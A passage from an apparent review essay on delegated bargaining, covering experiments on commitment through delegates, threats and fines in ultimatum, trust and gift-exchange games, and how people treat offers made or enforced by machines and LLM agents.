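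The experiment may also overstate the gain, because the proposer got the delegate for free. Sutan and Vranceanu point out that Fershtman and Gneezy paid the delegate with extra money, not out of the sum being divided. A proposer who has to pay a lawyer out of his own share might gain nothing overall. Software is closer to the free delegate in the experiment.

An intermediary can also cost the proposer money. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire agents from a competitive market to make their offers. Responders received significantly higher offers when principals had to use agents than when principals made the offers themselves. They conclude that the responder's power to reject and the structure of the agent's contract can both matter a good deal. For instance, an agent who mainly fears losing the deal has a reason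 to offer the responder more of the principal's money.

### When the responder sends the delegate

Fershtman and Gneezy's results for the responder look much more like an effect of commitment. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, a delegate helped whichever party sent one when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. But a responder who sent a delegate that the proposer couldn't observe got a smaller share than one who sent nobody.

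Katz's argument implies that a hidden contract should make no difference. Here it hurt the responder, because proposers expected her delegate to accept lower offers than she would. They were probably right. A person may reject an insulting offer out of anger, and a proposer who knows this offers more to be safe, even if the responder has never made a threat. A delegate has less reason to be angry, so a responder who sends one loses this protection, and a contract the proposer cannot see does not replace it.

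If people think about software in the same way, a seller who tells buyers that a program handles her offers, but doesn't tell them the program's limit, could do worse than one who answers her own messages. This is a guess because Fershtman and Gneezy's delegates were people.

### Instructions that only the delegate sees

A principal can bind a delegate very tightly without committing to anything in the eyes of the target. The experiment in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* shows the difference well. Online participants divided ten tokens, each worth 20 cents, and an agent made the offer for the proposer. The agent earned nothing from the round whatever happened. Depending on the version, the proposer's instruction to the agent was one of the following:

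- an exact offer that the agent had to make
- a suggestion that the agent could ignore
- a ceiling on the offer
- a floor under the offer

The responder knew which kind of instruction the agent had received but not the number in it.

The agents who were free to ignore the proposer partly followed his wishes. For each extra token he wanted to offer, they offered about a third to two fifths of a token more. A proposer who asked for an offer of 3 instead of 5 could therefore expect the actual offer to fall by less than one token. The agents adjusted their offers even though they had no money at stake and no reason to fear the proposer.

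Ceilings and floors constrained agents who would otherwise have crossed them. When a limit wasn't binding, agents treated it much like a suggestion, although a formal test rejected the hypothesis that agents responded identically to every kind of instruction. A loose limit can therefore backfire. If a proposer sets a ceiling of 8 only to rule out an absurd offer, the agent may offer more than under a ceiling of 6, even if the agent would have offered less than 6 without any ceiling.

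The responders' behaviour matters more for commitment, and the lowest offer they would accept was statistically the same for all four kinds of instruction. They were no more willing to accept a low offer from a proposer who bound his agent completely than from one who left the agent free. This is unsurprising, since responders couldn't see the limit and the offer was final in any case. However, the stakes were at most $2. Every version also included an agent, so the experiment can't show whether responders would have treated the proposer differently if he had made the offer himself.

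Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, studied delegates who haggle. They set out to explain why people who bargain face to face in a laboratory nearly always reach a deal, while bargaining outside it often breaks down. They argued that outside the laboratory, agents usually do the talking.

In one bargaining experiment, the two sides had different information about what the deal was worth. Each principal had two minutes alone with an agent and could set a price limit that the agent had to respect. The agents then met to bargain. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* reports that talks failed about 6% of the time when the principals met in person, and about 15% of the time when they sent agents whom they could instruct only once. Paying the agent a commission instead of a flat fee made surprisingly little difference. Flat-fee agents had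 no stake in a good price, so their principals compensated by setting tighter limits, and these limits were the main reason that talks failed.

Suppose a principal who negotiates face to face gets half of the gains when a deal is reached. If 6% of those negotiations fail, the principal gets 47% of the gains on average. An agent that fails 15% of the time would have to win about 55% of the gains in each successful deal to match that average.

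Agents tended to win a larger share for their side, but it is hard to attribute this to commitment, because the share was larger still when principals could consult their agents four times instead of once. A principal who can revise the instructions four times is less committed than one who has a single chance, and the other side should be able to wait for a better limit. If the gain came purely from commitment, the extra consultations should have reduced it. They may have helped because the principals learned how the talks were going.

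### Paying a manager to be aggressive

Huck and colleagues used 72 students in Berlin to test the two-firm game in which theory predicts that both owners will offer their managers a sales bonus and end up worse off. Each owner kept the same manager throughout. At the start of each of 15 "years", the owners chose contracts, which everyone in the market saw, and the managers then chose how much to produce. In two of the three versions, the managers chose output four times a year under the same contract.

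The owners chose the bonus in only 16% to 27% of cases, depending on the version. In the two versions with four decisions a year, they chose it less often as the game went on.

Given how managers actually behaved, owners did better to pay for profit alone, whatever the other owner did. In theory, an owner who is alone in offering the bonus earns 450, because her manager raises output to 28 and the rival's manager cuts his to 16. In the experiments, rival managers produced between 21 and 23 on average, slightly more than the normal 20. When the same two firms faced each other throughout, an owner who was alone in offering the bonus earned only about 293.

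The managers' pay tables show that a rival gave up little by resisting an aggressive manager. Suppose the aggressive manager produces 28. A rival paid for profit earns 33 points if he gives way and produces 16. If he produces 24 instead, he earns 26, a loss of 7, and the aggressive manager's pay drops by 29, from 67 to 38. Huck and colleagues interpret the rivals' high output as punishment by people who dislike earning less than their competitor.

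That is probably part of it, but the aggressive managers were also softer than their contracts implied. They produced about 24 to 26, and the best reply to 24 is 20. Some of the apparent defiance was therefore a sensible response to a manager who was less aggressive than predicted. When the same firms met repeatedly, a rival also had a selfish reason to hold firm, since doing so might persuade the other owner to drop the bonus. Rivals' output was highest in that version, at 23.

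Principals may also neglect contracts when they don't need them. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) includes a game with strategic complements, where each side's best reply to softer play is to soften too. In theory, principals in that game should give their agents cooperative incentives. They didn't, and Potters and Yang suggest that they may have had no reason to, because the agents already cooperated more than the theory predicted.

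### Commitment or a go-between?

These experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it risky to average them into a single verdict on delegation.

| Experiment | What bound the delegate? | What could the target see? | Paid to be tough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlaß and Miettinen | A minimum enforced by computer | The exact minimum | Nobody to pay | Responder earned about €2.30 more |
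| Fershtman and Gneezy, proposer's delegate | The offer was final anyway | The delegate's incentives | Yes | Proposer's share rose |
| Fershtman and Gneezy, responder's visible delegate | Pay | The delegate's incentives | Yes | Responder's share rose |
| Fershtman and Gneezy, responder's hidden delegate | Pay | Not the delegate's incentives | Yes, but out of sight | Responder's share fell |
| Schotter and colleagues | A price limit | Principal and agent conferred alone | Fee or commission, with little effect | More failed talks |
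| Huck and colleagues | A bonus contract, with output left open | The contract | Yes | Aggressive owners earned less |
| *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* | An exact offer, a ceiling, a floor or nothing | The kind of instruction, but not the number | No | Responders' minimums didn't change |

The best evidence for commitment comes from two comparisons that change what the target can see and little else. In Jena, responders did better when the proposer saw their minimum. Fershtman and Gneezy's responders did better when the proposer could see their delegate's incentives than when those were hidden. Simply having a go-between can't explain either result, because the Jena comparison used none and Fershtman and Gneezy's used one in both conditions.

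The effect of a go-between without commitment is much less consistent. It raised the proposer's share in Fershtman and Gneezy's study but lowered it in Choy and colleagues' study. A claim that "delegation works" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the delegate is committed.

In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, the other side didn't give way even though the commitment was visible and the delegate's pay was real. Resisting cost less there than in the Jena experiment, which may explain much of the difference. A manager who refuses to make room for an aggressive rival loses about a fifth of his pay in the example above, while a proposer in Jena who refuses to meet a €6 limit ends up with €2 instead of €6, a loss of two thirds. If so, a commitment needs more than visibility to get results unless defying it is expensive.

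None of these experiments compares a human delegate with a machine under both binding and revocable instructions. That would take four groups, in which either a person or a program enforces the responder's €6 minimum and the responder either can or can't override the delegate. The proposer would have to know whether she can. If machines help only because they are harder to override, a program should win her no more than a person when she can override either one. The experimenters would also have to ask the proposer, before he made his offer, how likely he thought the delegate was to refuse less than €6. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether he made a low offer because he doubted the minimum or because he resented it.

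## Does a threat fixed in advance provoke defiance?

People don't seem to defy a threat just because someone fixed it in advance. In the experiments that tested this, most of the threats that backfired were small and attached to large demands, and a strong threat worked better when the target could see it beforehand. It is less clear whether people resent the decision to threaten them.

Suppose the camera buyer is sure that the seller's program will reject anything below $150, and he still won't pay. He may think $150 is unfair, however she asks for it. He may think the price is fair but resent being threatened. Or he may have found a similar camera elsewhere for $155, so losing this one would hardly matter. The value of defiance in the earlier threat model, h, covers the unfair price and the resentment, while the other camera reduces what he loses by defying her. All three cases look the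 same to the seller, who still has her camera.

### Punishment before or after the work

*When Do Punishment Institutions Work?* (Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson, 2015) tested whether fixing a punishment in advance does harm in itself. In the experiment, 216 students at Williams College played ten rounds of a gift-exchange game, with a different pairing each round. The game is easiest to describe as one between an employer and a worker, though the instructions used neutral words. The employer has 100 points and pays a wage of 20 to 90, which the worker keeps whatever happens. The worker then chooses an effort level from 0 to 3. Efforts of 1, 2 and 3 cost the worker 4, 10 and 18 points, and earn the employer 30, 60 and 90. A worker who cares only about money chooses 0, so any effort in the ordinary game comes from goodwill.

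In the other versions, the employer could buy up to five punishment tokens at one point each. Each token took one point from the worker in the weak versions and three in the strong ones. In some versions, the employer had to show the worker the punishment for every effort level before the worker chose one. In the rest, the worker learned the punishment only after choosing.

| Punishment | When the worker learned of it | Average effort | Average wage |
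|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.06 | 48.7 |
| Weak | Before working | 0.59 | 32.9 |
| Weak | After working | 0.88 | 47.1 |
| Strong | Before working | 1.30 | 36.0 |
| Strong, from a schedule written blind | After working | 0.91 | 35.4 |
| Strong, chosen once the employer saw the effort | After working | 1.12 | 50.0 |

Weak punishment announced in advance cut effort by almost half, while strong punishment announced in advance produced the highest effort of all. Its lead over the ordinary game is statistically significant only if each player's first turn in a role is left out. This pattern suggests that the announcement itself wasn't what offended people, since announcing strong punishment should have offended them at least as much. In the most informative comparison, between the two strong versions in which employers wrote a full schedule, wages were nearly identical, but effort was 1.30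 when workers could see the schedule and 0.91 when they couldn't.

Aquino and colleagues mostly blame the employers for the weak version's poor results. Once employers could punish workers, they paid about 16 points less, and workers responded to lower wages with lower effort. After adjusting for the wage, effort in the weak version was no longer significantly below effort in the ordinary game. Many employers also wrote poor schedules, for example by punishing an effort of 1 as heavily as an effort of 0. In 63% of cases, doing nothing was still the worker's most profitable choice under the weak schedule.

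They also looked for spite, meaning workers who put in less effort than the threat made profitable. They counted 21 cases out of 180 in the weak version and 14 out of 180 in the strong one, and concluded that spite was rare. But spite could only show up where the schedule made some effort worthwhile, which was about 66 cases in the weak version and 102 in the strong one. As a share of those cases, the rates are roughly 32% and 14%, so spite may have been more common than they concluded. Some of the 32% may have been indifferent, because complying with a weak threat saved a worker one point at most. But a small taste for defiance would produce the same pattern, because it would change behaviour when defying means losing one point, and much less often when it means losing several.

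The strong, announced threat raised employers' average from 83 points in the ordinary game to 102 and lowered workers' average from 63 to 45. Aquino and colleagues didn't measure what the workers thought of their employers, and we can't infer it from their effort alone.

### A fine the investor could withhold

The best-known evidence that threats provoke people comes from *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003). In its experiment, an investor and a trustee each start with ten units of money. The investor sends some of his money to the trustee, the experimenters triple the amount sent, and the investor names the amount he would like back. The trustee then returns as much or as little as she likes. In one version, the investor can also commit to fining her four units if she returns less than he asked. If he chooses not to, she knows that he made that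 choice.

| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Investor sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Trustee returned, as a share of the tripled money | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor ended with | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended up with less than they started with. Those who could have threatened it but chose not to did best, which suggests that trustees rewarded their restraint. But the investors chose whether to threaten, and those who did were also less generous. Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for the amounts sent and requested, and threatening the fine was still associated with a return about 4.6 units lower. They couldn't adjust for everything that leads an investor to threaten.

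The threat of a fine reduced returns mainly when the investor asked for more than two thirds of the tripled money, which would leave him richer than the trustee. After such demands, trustees returned 22% under threat and 60% when the investor chose not to threaten a fine. With fairer demands, the figures were 35% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people punish greedy demands backed by a threat, and that threatening a fine in support of a fair request does little harm.

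One problem with this reading is that the fine was always four units, so a greedier demand was usually also one that the fine was too small to enforce. A trustee who receives 30 units and a request for 25 can pay 25 or lose four, so she has a reason to keep the money even if she isn't angry.

Most investors threatened the fine even when they had evidence that it was a poor choice. In a follow-up with 50 new pairs, Fehr and Rockenbach showed the investors how earlier trustees had responded with and without the fine, and 34 of the 50 still threatened it. Fehr and Rockenbach attributed this to a desire to see cheats punished. A principal choosing settings for a negotiating program could well have the same desire.

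### Threats that nobody chose

If trustees resent the investor's choice to threaten them, they should react less badly to a threat he didn't choose. *When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) repeated the game with 532 students, who each started with $10, and set the fine at $4. In some sessions the investor chose whether to threaten the fine. In the others, an experimenter drew envelopes from a box in front of the trustees to decide which of them would face the threat. The investors in those sessions didn't learn about the fine until the end, and the trustees knew that.

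Houser and colleagues focused on fair requests, meaning those for two thirds or less, and divided them by size. A $4 fine is severe compared with a request for less than $8, but weak compared with a larger one.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Request under $8: trustee returned all of it | 23% | 69% |
| Request of $8 or more: trustee returned nothing | 25% | 46% |

The threat tripled full compliance when it was large compared with the request, and nearly doubled outright refusal when it was small. Whether the investor chose the threat or it came out of the box made almost no difference. Under a weak threat, 43% of trustees returned nothing if the investor had chosen it, and 50% if it came out of the box. Under a severe threat, 72% returned everything if the investor had chosen it, and 65% if it came out of the box. Only about 57 trustees faced a weak threat, so the experiment could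 have missed a moderate effect of intentions, but it shows no sign of a large one.

Houser and colleagues think a threat makes people focus on earnings instead of guilt. Trustees who faced no fine often explained afterwards that they had returned money to avoid feeling guilty, whereas those who faced one talked about earnings. For a trustee who is thinking about earnings, keeping $15 and paying a $4 fine is an easy decision. A trustee who returns nothing under a weak threat is therefore making as much money as she can, rather than retaliating.

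Unfairness still seemed to matter. When the fine came from the box, trustees returned about 32% of the tripled money if the request was fair and 12% if it wasn't, although the unfair requests were again harder to enforce with a $4 fine. Five investors made requests that were unfair but enforceable. Each sent $1, demanded all $3 back and threatened the fine. The game allows no greedier request, but paying $3 is cheaper than losing $4, and four of the five trustees paid. Five cases are weak evidence, but these trustees behaved as if the size of the fine mattered more than the greed of the request.

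The strongest support for the idea that people resent the choice itself comes from an experiment without fines. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), a principal could set a minimum for what an agent had to do. The agent could not go below it, so doubts about credibility can't explain the response. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum than when he left them free, and most of those who did less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in a setting with informal agreements, and found that it disappeared when the minimum bound both parties.

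Imposing a minimum hurts a principal only if the other person would otherwise have given more out of goodwill. Employers often depend on that goodwill, as do investors in the trust game. The camera seller doesn't, because few buyers would pay $170 out of kindness when they could pay $150. This may be why the visible minimums in Jena, which also ruled out low offers, raised responders' earnings without any obvious backlash. The experiments on trust and effort therefore probably overstate the risk to a bargainer of showing a firm limit.

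### When anger does the work of commitment

Anger can also make a threat believable when nothing binds the threatener to carry it out. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) argue in *Martin's draft of Credible Threats* that stating the threat can be enough, because it changes how angry the threatener will be if the other person ignores it.

In one of their games, he moves first. He can share, which gives him $7 and her $13, or grab. If he grabs, she can accept $3 while he takes $17, or punish him, which leaves both with nothing. They define her frustration, F, as the payoff she expected minus the best she can still get. She then values an outcome at

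her money − θ × F × his money,

where θ measures how prone she is to anger. Suppose she expected him to share. After he grabs, F is 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to her and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. At that level, with $10 of disappointment, each dollar he keeps bothers her as much as losing 18 cents of her own. If she had expected him to grab, F would be 0 and she would take the $3.

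She could also send a message first, threatening to punish him if he grabs. If she thinks he believes it, she expects him to share. His grabbing would then be a nasty surprise and she really would punish him, so their shared belief in the threat makes it credible.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 people at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and payoffs. In half of the sessions, the second player could write to the first. First players shared 58% of the time when messages were possible, up from 41% when they were not. In the simpler of the two games, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When they grabbed instead, second players punished them 43% of the time after a threat and 18% of the time otherwise.

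The last comparison does not isolate the effect of making a threat, because people who intend to punish are more likely to say so. Those who sent more threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers. Across both games, the rate of punishment after a grab was 30% whether or not messages were possible. The players' stated plans are better evidence for the theory, because Dufwenberg and colleagues collected them in every round, including those that ended in sharing. In the simpler game, second players put the chance that they would punish a grab at 38% on average without messages and 45% with them.

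The threats worked partly because first players believed them too much. Their average estimate of the chance of punishment rose from 41% without messages to 60% with them. In the $7-or-$17 version, grabbing pays on average unless the chance of punishment is above 59%. Second players in that version punished 31% of grabs when messages were possible, so a first player who cared only about money should have grabbed more often.

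A machine with a fixed rule will refuse or strike whether or not anyone is disappointed, and whatever its principal expects. The contrast with the anger theory is sharpest when the threatener expects defiance. In that theory, a woman who expects him to grab despite her threat can't be disappointed when he does, so she takes the $3 instead of carrying out her threat, whereas a program would still punish him.

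The experiment can't show whether the threats angered their targets, because Dufwenberg and colleagues asked only the second players, who made the threats, about anger.

### Retaliation that nobody has to choose

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, built a laboratory version of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks if both would be destroyed. Pairs of students in Melbourne earned money from lotteries over 12 rounds. In each round, either player could buy a "rocket" for A$1 or pay A$1.50 to strike, and a 13th round allowed a last strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If the striker had fewer, the strike destroyed only the striker, and if they had equal numbers, it destroyed both.

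Striking never directly earned anyone money. Two players who cared only about earnings, and knew this about each other, would therefore have bought no rockets and stayed at peace, but these pairs did not.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Visible, one side starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
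| Same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When rockets were visible, no player attacked an opponent who had the same number. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, and all 12 stayed at peace, at a cost of A$12 each. In 17 pairs, one player fell behind. The other player attacked in 13 of these, and in nine of those 13 the attack came as soon as the gap opened.

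Retaliation between equals was automatic in this game. The software destroyed both sides after an attack, so the victim did not have to be angry or decide anything. A machine delegate is supposed to provide something close to this, and the threat worked every time. But the usual causes of defiance were also missing. The threat was strong, and its only demand, not to be attacked, is hard to call unfair. Because the rules supplied the retaliation, the only hostile choice to resent was the purchase of rockets. A threat used to demand money or territory may work less well, even if it is just as certain.

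Hiding the rockets kept the peace better than showing them. Schelling advised making a commitment visible, but he was writing about commitments worth showing. A visible arsenal deters attack if it matches the opponent's and invites attack if it doesn't. When the rockets were hidden, a would-be attacker had to consider that he might be the weaker side and would destroy only himself. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one side was at some point ahead without knowing it, and neither side attacked in any of them.

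Fear explains much of the violence in the version with a head start. Of the 21 pairs that fought, 15 did so when they were only half a rocket apart, so a single purchase could have reversed the advantage. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Trade made war much rarer by giving each side something to lose, but it didn't significantly change how many rockets the players bought.

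### What changes if a machine makes the threat

No one in these experiments had a machine make threats for them. The closest case is the envelope draw in Houser and colleagues' experiment, because trustees who drew a fine had no one on the other side to blame. But a person sets the terms of a delegated threat, as the seller did by picking the $150 limit.

Weak threats probably have the same effect when they come from a machine. If a small fine from a box makes people think about money instead of guilt, a small fine from a program should too. A principal who relies on goodwill would then do better to make no threat.

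It is much harder to predict whether a target would take offence. He might see less malice in a limit that applies to every buyer. Or he might see more, because the seller decided to refuse him before he spoke and can't blame her temper. It also isn't clear that he would overestimate a program's threat the way the first players in Virginia overestimated a person's, because they were guessing at someone's temper and he would be guessing whether the seller can still switch the program off.

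## How do people treat someone who is represented by a machine?

People usually treat someone a little worse when a machine makes that person's decisions. They offer less, trust less and cooperate less often. A machine that behaves fairly can avoid at least some of this penalty. Anger at the person behind the machine seems to explain little of the penalty.

An older experiment suggests the opposite effect, that a low offer should cause less offence when it comes from a machine. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995), responders in an ultimatum game accepted unequal offers more readily from a random device than from a person who stood to gain. The source of the offer wouldn't have mattered if they had only disliked getting less than the other player, so they were apparently also rejecting that player's choice to short-change them.

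But a random device doesn't act on anyone's behalf. The player who gains from a random offer did nothing to bring it about, so rejecting the offer punishes someone innocent. The camera seller, however, chose the $150 limit herself and receives any money the program makes, so a buyer who resents the limit can blame her.

People can also be kinder to a machine when someone benefits from its earnings, since there is little point in being generous to a machine that earns money for no one. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch found in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, cite evidence that people may respond more favourably to an AI agent when they understand that a human benefits from its earnings. That evidence comes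 from *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, by Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), and from a 2024 ultimatum experiment. In the 2024 experiment, people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its own gains, but they were more willing to pass up higher payoffs when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

When a machine represents a person in an ultimatum game, other players can give up money either to be generous to that person or to punish them. A proposer is generous by offering more than he needs to, while a responder punishes by rejecting an offer, which costs both the responder and the person the machine represents money.

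### When ChatGPT makes the decision

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decisions. That player still received the money, so the other player's choices always affected a person.

In the ultimatum game, players had 10 units to divide. The trust game was like Fehr and Rockenbach's, but with no fine and only 2 units to send, which became 6 when sent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, each player earns more by cooperating if the other cooperates, and by defecting if the other defects. In the coordination game, players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five.

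| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT acting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a sender, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

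Every difference in the table is statistically significant, though the last one is only about 1%. People who had used ChatGPT before imposed about the same penalty as people who hadn't.

Dvorak and colleagues also varied how ChatGPT became involved. In one version, it took over at random in half of cases, and the other player made separate choices for a person and for ChatGPT. In a second, players could hand their decisions to ChatGPT, and the other player could again respond differently depending on who was deciding. In a third, players could hand over their decisions secretly.

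To compare the versions, Dvorak and colleagues combined the seven decisions into an index, on which higher scores mean choices that tend to raise earnings. When chance had imposed ChatGPT, people scored 0.65 towards it and 0.69 towards a person. When the other player had chosen it, they scored 0.63 and 0.71. The gap doubled, but resentment of people who delegate can't explain all of the increase, because about half of it came from better treatment of people who could have delegated and didn't. On a similar index of prosocial behaviour, which covered only choices made towards ChatGPT, people scored 0.55 when delegation was imposed and 0.53 when it was chosen, which wasn't a significant difference. On average, players rated open delegation as slightly appropriate.

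Secret delegation carried no penalty, because people who couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT acted as if they faced a person. They scored 0.71, no lower than people who knew they faced a person, even though they thought others were likely to delegate.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a machine will make a threat more credible. The target has to know about the machine to see its principal as committed, but that knowledge also brings the penalty. The camera seller might do best to show the buyer a binding limit without emphasizing what enforces it.

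### Machines that demand and machines that enforce

A threat combines a demand with enforcement, such as "pay $150, or the program will keep the camera." *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) suggests that people judge these two parts differently when a machine does them. Its 2,658 participants rated how socially appropriate various choices were on a scale from −1 to 1. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings show what people think others approve of rather than what anyone would do.

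The first experiment, with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom, used the dictator game, in which one player divides £10 and the other has no say. People rated an equal split highest, whether it was chosen by a person or by a language model acting for a person (its principal). They rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when the model chose them, including every split that favoured its principal. A model that kept £6 for its principal scored 0.21 lower than a person who kept £6, and a model that divided the money equally scored 0.20 lower than a person who did the same. People therefore objected to a machine making the decision at all, as well as to its stinginess.

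In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. The table shows how the ratings changed when a machine took one of the two roles, compared with a game between two people.

| Offer to the responder, out of 10 | A machine made the offer | A machine rejected the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
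| 4 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 6 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

The only statistically significant changes in the table are for machines that offered 6 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou write in their abstract that it is more appropriate to reject offers from machines than from humans, but they found this only for generous offers. People thought it was no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a machine than one from a person.

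Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object when a machine gives away too much of its principal's money. That is a slightly odd reason to approve of rejecting an offer, because rejecting an offer of 8 costs the principal the remaining 2. Perhaps such an offer looks like a mistake when a machine makes it.

The right-hand column matters more to the camera seller, whose program only refuses offers. Overall, people rated a machine's rejection no worse than a person's, though this doesn't prove that they see no difference. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to disapprove of a machine that rejects offers, because they thought people see machines as tools with no standing to punish anyone. For an offer of 0, the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a rating 0.20 lower for the machine. This uncertainty matters because a principal most wants a machine to reject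 the lowest offers.

A machine probably attracts less criticism for enforcing a minimum than for taking a share, although this comparison is loose because the two experiments took place in different countries and asked about different actions. If it holds, the way a principal describes the delegate's job may matter. "The program turns down anything under $150" describes enforcement, while "the program has decided that you should pay $150" is a demand, even though the buyer has the same choice in both cases.

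It is also unclear how far people act on these judgements. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two studies with contrasting results. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected low offers from an AI system more often than low offers from a person, whereas Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people reacted worse to low offers from people than to those from computers. Niszczota and Antoniou think unfair offers from modern AI may now provoke an emotional reaction that offers from cruder machines did not. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit Borthakur and colleagues' result well if the machine in that experiment was also unsophisticated, as Niszczota and Antoniou believe.

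### The price of an AI label

Unlike proposers in the ultimatum game, the people Godazgar and colleagues studied could choose whom to make a deal with. In the study, 2,234 people bargained online in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at first and steadily lost value over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds together. The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew their own label.

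In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players with the human label. They took part in slightly fewer final agreements (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. They earned less even when all three players agreed.

The difference began with the first offer. When players labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labeled as AI, who did not know about their label, offered 3.2 and 2.6.

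These are cuts of 20% to 28%, compared with 6% for the ultimatum-game offers in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. Competition may explain some of the difference. A proposer in the ultimatum game gets nothing if the responder rejects the offer, while a player with two possible partners can choose the other one. If competition does matter, the penalty should be smaller for a seller with a rare camera than for one of fifty sellers with the same model.

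Godazgar and colleagues expected people to treat an AI agent better if they thought it was working for someone. They told some groups that their opponents might include AI agents, and the others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. This difference in wording had almost no effect on average earnings per round.

| Description of the AI | Players with the human label | Players with the AI label | Gap |
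|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 88.1p | 72.1p | 16.0p |
| Delegate for a person | 87.8p | 73.0p | 14.8p |

A non-significant difference between two gaps doesn't show that they are equal, so Godazgar and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. They had set that size in advance at a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely earnings vary), which came to about 7.1 pence. They estimated that calling the AI a delegate narrowed the gap by 0.7 pence. The range they used for the test ran from narrowing it by 7.2 pence to widening it by 5.7 pence. Because 7.2 is over the limit, the test narrowly failed, with p = 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05.

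The test's narrow failure matters less than it seems. If the limit had been based on variation across individual rounds instead of across players, it would have been 11.8 pence and the test would have passed easily (p = 0.002). But even under the stricter limit, the test could have passed if calling the AI a delegate removed almost half of the penalty, which was about 15 pence in total. The experiment makes it unlikely that a human beneficiary eliminates the penalty, but a beneficiary could still reduce it substantially.

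Players may also have paid little attention to whom the AI worked for. They read the description before the game, but the screen showed an "AI" label in both versions. The check at the end asked whether they remembered their opponents' labels, so players who had forgotten the description could still pass it.

People made every decision, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label. A real delegate might bargain differently, and so might the person it represents. For example, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) found in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* that people made fairer decisions when they acted through an agent.

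### Can a machine earn better treatment?

Players in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment treated ChatGPT no better when it was tailored to the person it represented, even though they thought the tailoring made its choices more like that person's. For the tailoring, some players answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as a person with those preferences might.

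Work by Globig and colleagues (2026), cited by Godazgar and colleagues, suggests that people respond to a machine delegate more as they would to a human when they read a description of it as having aims. Judging by its title, that work is about a gap in people's predictions, so the description may help by making the machine seem easier to predict.

The evidence is stronger for fair behaviour. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Chinese university students play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before each choice. Some students played each other, and others played OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which had one of three personas. The selfish persona pursued its own gain, the cooperative one tried to help its partner, and the fair one balanced both players' interests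 but put its own slightly first. In the main version of the experiment, the students knew whether they were playing people or machines.

The students cooperated with the fair machine about as often as with each other. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish machine, and also with the cooperative one, even though it almost never let them down. The fair machine sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did well because it behaved more like a person, who is willing to cooperate but will stop if the other side takes advantage.

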